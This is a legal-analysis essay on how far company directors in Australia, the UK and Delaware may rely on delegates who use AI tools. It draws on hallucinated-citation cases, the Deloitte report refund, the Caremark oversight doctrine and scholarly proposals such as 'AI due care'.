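Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalised jobseekers who missed their obligations. After the department published the report in mid-2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of the fee, though not because of a court ruling. The department had paid a reputable firm for expert work, and section 189 is meant to protect that kind of reliance.

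Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be right, since a recommendation can be sound even if a footnote is false, but invented sources make it harder to know how much of the analysis anyone had checked.

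Rudge became suspicious partly because the report attributed a book to a colleague who, as far as he knew, had never written it. Few company directors would have noticed this. If a board had commissioned a similar report from Deloitte and followed it, section 189 would probably have presumed that the directors' reliance was reasonable, provided they had assessed the advice for themselves and seen no sign of trouble. The section does not obviously require directors to check an expert's footnotes. But after Rudge's discovery, a board would have had good reason to ask for evidence that someone had checked the rest of the report.

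### The cases side by side

| Case | Who relied on whom | Legal basis | Outcome | What mattered about checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fortis v Krafton* | Chief executive on ChatGPT | Breach of contract | Gill reinstated; earnout period extended; damages still to be decided | He went ahead despite warnings from a colleague and from ChatGPT |
| *WLLHLL v Drebber* | Two directors on ChatGPT | Shareholder oppression | Receiver to sell all the shares | They took no legal advice, even after Landes pointed out the error |
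| *Wadsworth v Walmart* | Two lawyers on a co-signer who used AI | Rule 11 | Fines for all three; AI user lost permission to appear | Each signer must make a reasonable inquiry |
| *Johnson v Dunn* | Drafter and practice head on a partner who used ChatGPT | The court's inherent power to discipline lawyers | Three lawyers reprimanded and disqualified; firm spared | Trust in a partner did not excuse them; the firm had taken reasonable precautions |
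| *Lacey v State Farm* | One law firm on another that used AI | Rules of procedure and the court's inherent power | Firms paid about $31,000; individuals spared | Nobody checked, and the corrected brief still contained errors |
| *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* | Solicitors on a barrister and on a client | Lawyers' duties to the court | Referrals to regulators | The duty to check covers other people's AI research |
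| Deloitte report | Government department on Deloitte | Commercial agreement; no ruling | Partial refund | An outside academic found the errors |

### How far the rulings apply to directors

*Krafton* is the least relevant of these cases. A company that breaks a contract is liable even if it took excellent advice, so the quality of Kim's adviser could not have given Krafton a defense. Section 141(e) protects the directors of a Delaware corporation from personal liability, but it does not protect a company from claims by the people it has contracted with. Krafton is a South Korean company, and the case was in Delaware because Delaware law governed the contract. If Krafton's shareholders sued Kim for the cost of the affair, Korean law would normally govern the claim.

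The safe harbour in section 189 was not available in the Lanmar case either. It applies when a court is deciding whether a director performed a director's duty, whereas oppression depends on how unfairly the conduct treated a shareholder. But Black J's remark about a "prudent choice of adviser" resembles the competence test, because he was judging ChatGPT on the specific matter the two directors had asked about. A court applying section 180, the ordinary duty of care, could easily judge an AI system the same way.

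The lawyers' cases look the most similar to a board's reliance on a manager, but the legal duty is very different. A lawyer who signs a court document personally vouches for it and cannot pass that responsibility to a colleague, whereas the law allows and expects directors to delegate. Cranford trusted a more senior lawyer and apparently had no particular reason to doubt him. A director who trusted an experienced manager in the same way would have a good claim to protection under section 190(2), and in *ASIC v Bekier* the non-executives who had trusted management's reassuring papers won.

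On other facts, company law would probably reach the same result as these courts. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had no reasonable grounds to think his client was a competent legal researcher, so he would also fail the competence test. K&L Gates had more of an excuse for its first brief than for its second, because Wilner had asked about two citations before the firm filed the second. Directors who corrected two errors in a board paper and accepted the rest without reading it would have a similarly weak excuse.

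Company law would probably be more lenient than *Lacey* was towards people who did not know that AI was involved. In *Lacey*, K&L Gates had to pay even though its lawyers did not know. Simpson Grierson, writing about New Zealand, suggests only that directors may need to inquire if there are signs that the person they rely on has used AI.

### Why a rule for citations would not suit most board decisions

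Judges can insist that lawyers check every citation because each check is quick and the answer is usually clear. Checking the 27 citations in *Lacey* at five minutes each would have taken a little over two hours. Reviewing the insurer's 10,000 settlements at twenty minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work, and two competent reviewers might still disagree about the right amounts. Requiring the directors, or even the claims manager, to check every settlement would remove most of the reason for using the system.

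In a September 2026 case in Australia's Federal Court, the judge cancelled a hearing to allow time to verify AI summaries of more than 7,500 documents, according to Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court rules on cost impacts of AI use*. Even at two minutes each, comparing the summaries with the documents would take 250 hours. A court may well want every summary checked when they are used for evidence, because one wrong summary could decide a case. A board using similar summaries for an overview of its contracts could reasonably check a random sample and read the most important contracts in full.

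According to Neely, the Australian decision in *Rogers v McDonald's Australia* requires AI tools to be traceable and testable, keep information confidential and operate under a person's supervision. Traceability could be a serious obstacle for opaque systems if it meant following how the model turned an input into an output. If it means being able to find the document behind a statement, a good summarising tool can meet the requirement, and so could the insurer's system if it listed the medical reports it had used.

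For a board, the most useful comparison may be with Butler Snow as a firm. Its management had not read the motions and could not sensibly have read every motion its lawyers filed. Manasco looked at what the firm had done to prevent the problem and how it responded. A court would want to know much the same about directors who had delegated claims to a manager. But this was one trial judge's decision about whether to punish a firm, and Wilner made two firms pay on fairly similar facts. Manasco's decision also did not settle what Butler Snow might owe its client.

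The reported cases are also a skewed sample. In litigation, the other side has a strong incentive to look up every citation, and it is easy to prove that a case was invented. A board paper has no opposing side with that incentive, and a reserve that is 15% too low may look reasonable for years. The large number of rulings against lawyers therefore does not show that lawyers rely on AI more carelessly than managers do.

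None of the rulings above applied section 190 or section 141(e) to a delegate's use of AI. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin writes that the courts have issued warnings and that cases will "undoubtedly" follow. It quotes Bell as saying it is easy to imagine a wave of litigation over how companies and their directors use AI.

When such a case comes, much will depend on what the directors wrote down at the time. Neely proposes that a stranger should be able to tell from a board's minutes which analysis came from AI and which reasoning was the directors' own. That standard is sensible for a decision the board makes itself, such as setting the reserve, but it works less well for 10,000 delegated settlements, because the directors had no reasoning of their own about any of them. For those, the useful record would show why the directors trusted the claims manager, what they knew about how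 the manager used the system, and what they did when something looked wrong.

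## How courts could demand more inquiry, and the case against it

No court has decided how much a board must ask about a delegate's use of AI, so the first judges to face the question will have some freedom in answering it. They could demand more of directors in at least four ways, by expecting every director to know something about AI, requiring more inquiry when more is at stake, drawing conclusions from missing records, or reading a duty of "AI due care" into existing law. A stricter standard would probably matter most in Australia and the UK and least in Delaware.

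### A minimum knowledge of AI for every director

Since *ASIC v Healey*, an Australian director cannot excuse a mistake in the accounts by saying that the accounts were the accountants' responsibility. A court could take the same view of AI. The legal basis would be the duty of care in section 180(1), along with Lee J's statement in *ASIC v Bekier* that all directors must take reasonable steps to put themselves "in a position to guide and monitor the ...". Bell thinks it arguable that this now requires close knowledge of how the company uses AI to make decisions. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) read the UK's section 174 as requiring every director to have some ability to question the company's AI systems, and directors with technical expertise to have more.

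The law firm Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* calls for directors to have enough fluency to evaluate management's risk assessments and recognise red flags. Nobody suggests that they should learn to program. The insurer's directors might need to know that a system's wrong figures can look as certain as its right ones, that a good average can hide a high error rate for one type of claim, and that a new version needs new tests. Most directors could learn this in an afternoon.

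The comparison with financial literacy is imperfect, though. Middleton J's ruling in *Healey* concerned financial statements, which the directors themselves had to approve. Accounts also follow published standards and look much the same from one company to the next. Company law doesn't require boards to approve a yearly statement of how their AI systems performed, and there is no agreed format for one. In *Daniels v Anderson*, the New South Wales Court of Appeal also thought it unreasonable to expect every director to have equal knowledge of every aspect of the business, because a board benefits from people with different backgrounds.

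The main drawbacks are the need for training and a smaller pool of potential directors. In a 2025 PwC survey of 638 American directors that Bell cites, 38% believed that their boards did not get enough education on AI. What directors learn may also go out of date quickly. Bell notes that O'Malley's chapter on AI and directors, finished in May 2024, was not published until August 2025. Courts would set a more lasting standard by expecting directors to know which questions to ask than by expecting them to know how current systems work.

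### More inquiry when more is at stake

Delaware's oversight duty offers a model for a standard that rises with the stakes. It comes from *Caremark* (1996), where stockholders sued the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has systems that give the board timely and accurate information. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, by Irvin, Tucker and colleagues, quotes the test that the Delaware Supreme Court adopted ten years later in *Stone v Ritter*. Directors are liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it.

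*Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) tied the duty to the risks that matter most to the company. Three people had died in a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell, and the alleged facts suggested that the directors had made no good-faith effort to monitor it at board level. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* says the ruling made it easier for oversight claims to survive a motion to dismiss.

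The claims system is about as central to the insurer as food safety was to the ice-cream maker in *Marchand*. Under a standard modelled on that case, the insurer's directors would need to know who is responsible for the system, get regular reports on its errors, and make sure that bad news reaches them. They would not need to monitor minor systems, such as the software that sorts the post.

Matera (2026), in *Algorithmic Oversight*, points out that when AI does the monitoring, directors also need to watch for signs that the monitoring has failed, such as an alert rate that stays the same for no apparent reason. An unexplained drop can also be a sign. Suppose the insurer's fraud detector flagged 300 of 10,000 claims last year and 60 this year. Fraud may have fallen, but if other insurers report more of it, the detector has probably stopped working properly. A board that saw only the lower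 number might take it as good news.

An Australian court could reach a similar result without relying on Delaware law. Sections 180(1) and 190(2) both refer to the circumstances, and a judge could treat high stakes as one of them even if nobody had seen a warning sign. In the UK, *Barings* already makes the extent of supervision depend on the facts.

A scaled standard would cause disputes about which systems are important. It could also lead boards to neglect small errors that a system repeats many times. If the insurer's billing software overcharges 400,000 customers by $15 each, the total is $6 million, although no single bill would seem to need a director's attention.

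### An adverse inference from missing records

If no record shows how a company used or checked an AI system, a court could also infer that nobody checked it. The law of evidence already provides a basis for this. In *Jones v Dunkel* (1959), the High Court of Australia held that if a party fails without explanation to call an expected witness, the judge may infer that the evidence would not have helped that party. The inference cannot fill a gap in the other side's case. Delaware's Court of Chancery went a little further in *Hughes v Hu* (2020). It held that if a company ought to have a document showing that something happened and cannot produce it, the court may infer at the pleading stage, in the plaintiff's favour, that it did not happen.

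In practice, directors would need to keep a short record of which system the delegate used, what tests it underwent, and why the board found the results good enough. In Australia, this record would matter most for reliance under section 189. If a judge inferred from its absence that the directors had made no independent assessment, they would not get the presumption that their reliance was reasonable. The record would make less difference for delegation under section 190(2), where directors are already expected under Bell to justify their trust.

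How much a missing record proves depends on how many careful boards keep one. Imagine 100 boards, of which 50 had their systems checked and 50 did not:

| | Most careful boards keep records | Few careful boards keep records |
|---|---|---|
| Careful boards with a record | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Careless boards with a record | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| All boards without a record | 55 | 85 |
| Share of those that did not check | 91% | 59% |

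Today the right-hand column is probably closer to the truth. In the Deloitte survey described earlier, many public companies had no policy on directors' use of AI. A judge who held the lack of a record against a board in 2026 would therefore penalise quite a few careful boards. Drawing an inference from a missing record will become fairer as more companies adopt such policies.

The other danger is paperwork that nobody reads. Montagnani and Passador use the sociologist Michael Power's phrase "rituals of verification" for audits and documents that replace judgment. Board minutes could become such a ritual, and a court would then have a record but no better evidence of care.

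Directors may also fear that a full record would help anyone who sues them. If the minutes show that the board learned of 300 errors and kept the system, a claimant will quote them. This danger is smaller than it looks in Delaware. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that thorough reporting of serious, recurring risks does not in itself establish bad faith, and recommends that boards record how they dealt with those risks.

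### "AI due care"

Montagnani and Passador make the most ambitious proposal. They present "AI due care" as a way of reading the existing duty of care when algorithms shape the board's decisions, rather than as a new duty. It has three parts: enough technological literacy to question the systems, a process for anticipating risks before they cause harm, and attention to values such as transparency and non-discrimination. They want boards to get independent advice, have systems reviewed internally, insist on traceable outputs, and ask for written reasons alongside statistical results. They also suggest a separate AI committee.

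In one of their examples, a company's system, trained on past performance, gradually moves staff out of rural areas. Profits rise and the board asks no questions. Months later a parliamentary inquiry finds a pattern of exclusion, and the directors cannot explain who set the system's parameters or why. These directors might well escape liability under the ordinary red-flag rule, since everything they saw was encouraging, but under AI due care they would be at fault for never asking who might lose out.

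Montagnani and Passador distinguish three kinds of such failures. *Procedural neglect* means lacking the required risk controls or documents, and *epistemic abdication* means having the documents but never questioning the system. The most serious is *structural complicity*, in which directors knowingly tolerate a dangerous system or avoid an audit because of what it might find. These distinctions are useful because a board that chose not to learn of a problem deserves different treatment from one that never heard of it.

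The proposal would also narrow the business judgment rule. Board Agenda, a trade publication, quotes Montagnani and Passador as wanting to keep the rule's protection only for directors "who can demonstrate informed stewardship" and who document why they relied on a machine. A director who made a sensible decision but could not meet these conditions would lose the protection.

AI due care requires more understanding than anyone has. Montagnani and Passador write that directors need not read code, but also that they must govern the systems' "internal logics" and that systems must be "understood and challengeable". If understanding means knowing how an opaque system reached its answer, no board could comply, and a system's written reasons are too unreliable to provide that knowledge. The proposal is workable if directors need only understand what the system is for, how often it fails and whom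 it fails, but then it differs less from the present duty than its name suggests.

It also relies on an overstated reading of *Marchand*. The Supreme Court held only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to go forward, but Montagnani and Passador present the decision as a finding that the directors had breached their duty.

### What would need legislation

Courts could adopt much of this by interpreting the duty of care, because the duty is so general. They have less freedom when a statute already lists the conditions for protection.

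| Proposal | What a court could do | What a legislature would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum knowledge | Find that a reasonable director would know the basic limits of AI | Require a qualification, a course or an AI expert on the board |
| Inquiry scaled to the stakes | Treat high stakes as a reason to ask more, or AI as "mission critical" | Specify which systems boards must review, and how often |
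| Adverse inference | Infer from an unexplained gap that no check took place | Require companies to keep AI records, or reverse the burden of proof |
| AI due care | Use it as a guide to what reasonable care involves | Add documentation to the conditions of a statutory safe harbour |

The last row matters particularly in Australia because section 180(2) sets four conditions for the business judgment rule, and a court cannot add a fifth just because it would be sensible. Delaware's judges developed their own rule and could in principle change it.

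Legislation could also give directors more certainty. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* notes that American public companies must have independent audit committees and codes of ethics, so directors who follow those rules can reasonably expect no court to call them "utter failures". They have no comparable baseline for AI. A statute requiring an annual test of important systems would be a burden, but boards would at least know in advance what they had to do.

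### Whether the standard changes or only the evidence

Matera argues in *From Red Flags to Black Boxes* (2026) that none of this requires a new legal standard in Delaware. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Matera explains that oversight liability still depends on bad faith, and that AI changes only how directors show good faith. Directors don't have to understand how a model works internally or guarantee that it works. If the model misses a problem and no warning appears, they cannot have consciously ignored a warning.

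Matera expects courts to look for evidence of a genuine effort: minutes that record a real discussion, documented validation, regular reviews, careful supervision of vendors and a way for problems to reach the board. Directors may still rely on officers and experts under section 141(e), but Matera warns that blind reliance does not qualify and that a board should revisit its reasons for trusting a system. AI also produces more records than older methods, and these could help either side in litigation.

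Matera's list is quite similar to Montagnani and Passador's, and they too say the formal standard stays the same. They would disagree about a board that sincerely tried to supervise a system but never understood it well enough to question it. Matera considers an honest effort enough, but Montagnani and Passador doubt that courts should defer to a decision the directors could not really assess.

Matera's distinction between standard and evidence works best in Delaware, where a court can ask separately whether the directors acted in bad faith. In Australia and the UK, courts ask what a reasonable director would have done, which depends partly on what directors usually do. If most insurers start testing their systems every year, a board that does not test will look careless, even though the wording of section 180(1) has not changed.

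### Hindsight, cost and caution

The oldest objection to a stricter standard is that judges would apply it with hindsight. Bell cites the best-known version, which Allen gave in a 1989 case over the sale of RJR Nabisco. Allen wrote that how much information to gather before a decision "is itself a business judgment", which courts are poorly equipped to make. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that often advises boards, describes the Delaware position as requiring "neither omniscience nor infallibility".

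AI makes it more tempting to judge with hindsight because a system is easy to test after a failure. A claimant's expert could run the insurer's system on 200 groups of customers and would expect about ten to show a statistically significant disadvantage at the usual 5% level, even if the system treated everyone alike. The worst result would look damning if presented on its own. Courts should therefore ask which tests a sensible company would have run at the time, much as Lee J did with the directors' unasked questions in *Bekier*.

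One objection to the proposals above is that checking an AI's work can use up the time it saves. Rechecking all 10,000 of the insurer's settlements would do that, but none of the proposals requires it, and checking a random sample takes far less time.

The objection is much stronger for small companies. An insurer that handles 200 claims a year with an error rate of 2% makes four errors. A reviewer who recognises every error would have to check 105 claims, more than half of them, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A court that expected the same level of assurance from every company would in effect tell small ones not to use AI, or to pool their testing through a vendor or trade association.

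The third worry is that directors would avoid useful systems to protect themselves. Irvin and colleagues explain that personal liability has this effect because even a small risk of a ruinous loss is a serious problem for the person who bears it. For example, a claims system might save the insurer $5 million a year but leave each director with a 1% chance of owing $10 million. The shareholders would get the savings, while the risk would cost each director $100,000 on average, which could be most of a year's fee. Irvin and colleagues suggest that companies promise to indemnify directors who rely in good faith on officers' information, including information that AI helped to create. Such promises reduce the fear but are worth little if the company is insolvent.

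There is little evidence on how directors would respond to a demand for more inquiry. Many might keep using AI but stop mentioning it, which would be worse than either open use or none. A standard that applied only to AI would encourage this concealment. A standard that required reasonable evidence of accuracy from any method, including a manager's intuition, would give directors less reason to prefer an untested person to a tested system.

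### Whether directors may have to use AI

Avoiding AI may not be safe for directors either. In a passage Bell quotes, Locke and Bird describe directors as caught "between a rock and a hard place". If they refuse to use a helpful system because they cannot exercise independent judgment over it, they may fail to act in the company's best interests.

Several scholars see the beginnings of a duty to use AI in the requirement that directors be informed. Andrew Godwin suggests that using AI to assist the board is likely to help directors show that they rationally believed in their decision. Florian Möslein thinks the duty to act on an informed basis "may well evolve" into a duty to obtain AI systems' predictions. O'Malley goes furthest. Delaware law expects directors to consider all material facts that they can reasonably obtain, and he argues that AI makes far more facts obtainable, such as the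 true value of a takeover target or the likely proceeds of a share offering. Montagnani and Passador add that failing to use AI could become a breach once an industry treats its use as standard.

An old shipping case supports demanding more inquiry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm, because a working radio would have warned the crews. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

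Bell partly accepts the argument. He thinks that, for decisions that depend on large amounts of data, directors may increasingly benefit from asking whether they have consulted appropriate AI programs to support or check their view. But he finds it too prescriptive to say that a board must consult the whole "universe" of digital information. Boards often have to decide quickly, and in his view they need only enough reliable information to do so.

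The wording of the Australian rule supports Bell. Section 180(2) requires directors to inform themselves "to the extent they reasonably believe to be appropriate", so a board that considered using an AI tool and decided against it could still meet this requirement. The radio comparison also has limits, since a radio was cheap and the weather report it received was plainly relevant, while a chatbot's opinion on a merger has no comparable record of being useful.

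A duty to use AI is most plausible where good evidence shows that a system does the job better. If the insurer's system has estimated claims costs to within 3% for five years while the actuary has been off by 15%, directors who ignore the system should have a reason. They might reasonably say that the company has just started to insure a new kind of risk, for which the system has no track record. They would need the same evidence, such as test results for this type of claim, to justify either using the system or rejecting it.

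### Why a stricter standard may change little in Delaware

In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Smith v Van Gorkom* that a company's directors had been grossly negligent in approving its sale after about two hours' consideration, relying largely on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. The legislature responded the next year with section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's charter, its founding document, remove directors' personal liability for damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law. Most large Delaware companies have such a clause.

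If the insurer were a Delaware company with this clause, its directors would owe no damages even if a court held that every director must understand the basics of AI and that this board did not. Many cases would end before such a ruling. A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must usually first ask the board to bring the claim, or show that asking would be futile, for example because most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Directors face no such likelihood for carelessness that the charter excuses. *Judge Dismisses Derivative Action For Failure To Plead Demand Futility* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a dismissal on this ground, where the shareholder had brought no claim outside the charter's protection.

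The same clause would not help directors in the other two jurisdictions. Section 199A of Australia's Corporations Act forbids a company to exempt its officers from liability to it, and section 232 of the UK Companies Act makes such exemptions void. In Australia, ASIC can also seek penalties and bans, as it did against Bekier and Martin, so a director may face either for carelessness even if the company never sues.

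Delaware plaintiffs can avoid the charter clause by bringing an oversight claim, but then they must prove bad faith. Two cases against Boeing's directors show how much a board can improve its position by setting up a proper reporting system. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a claim over the 737 MAX crashes to proceed. The board had meanwhile created an aerospace safety committee and made other reforms. After a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in January 2024, stockholders sued again, this time naming 25 current and former directors and officers. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the whole case in August 2026 because the allegations did not support an inference of bad faith. According to Debevoise, a red flag must clearly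 signal illegality or impending damage to the company and be closely related to the harm that followed, and the directors must have consciously ignored it.

An insurer's board would probably avoid liability if it received regular reports on its claims system, discussed them and made the wrong decision, but it might not if it learned the system was unlawfully underpaying injured customers and did nothing for a year. In February 2026 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let claims proceed against some directors and officers of eXp World Holdings who had allegedly failed to respond to clear signs of sexual misconduct (Akin, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures*, 2026).

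The *Marchand* trial ended in late March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026). The article said the directors would very probably win, although their evidence about how Blue Bell monitored red flags had "raised the court's eyebrows". There appears to be no judgment yet. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, as Shiman recounts in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* series, but the parties settled on the second day.

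A stricter standard could still affect senior officers of Delaware companies. In *McDonald's* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that officers have oversight duties within their own areas, and a charter cannot protect them against claims brought by or on behalf of the company. An executive who ran the claims department and never had the system tested would therefore be more exposed to liability than the directors, though a plaintiff would generally still have to show gross negligence.

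Montagnani and Passador also argue that relying on a badly chosen system can breach the duty of loyalty, for example if a director has an undisclosed financial interest in the vendor whose system recommends acquisitions. That example is convincing and needs no new law. But they would extend the argument to directors who negligently let a biased system serve their own interests. There is good reason to expect Delaware courts to reject that extension, because it could let claims about carelessness with AI avoid the charter clause.

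No Delaware court appears to have decided an oversight claim about AI on its merits. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, found none as of May 2026. In what is probably the closest case, from 2024, a shareholder alleged that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent from pooling customer data to train AI. The judge dismissed the case because the shareholder should have asked the board to sue first, according to Law360's *Delaware Vice Chancellor Shareholder Does Not Show Presuit Demand Was Futile* (2024). In a California federal court, a shareholder accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring warnings that the company was unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. Both suits concern how companies obtain data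 to build AI, so even a ruling against Alphabet's directors might offer little guidance on a board that relied on a manager who in turn relied on an AI system.
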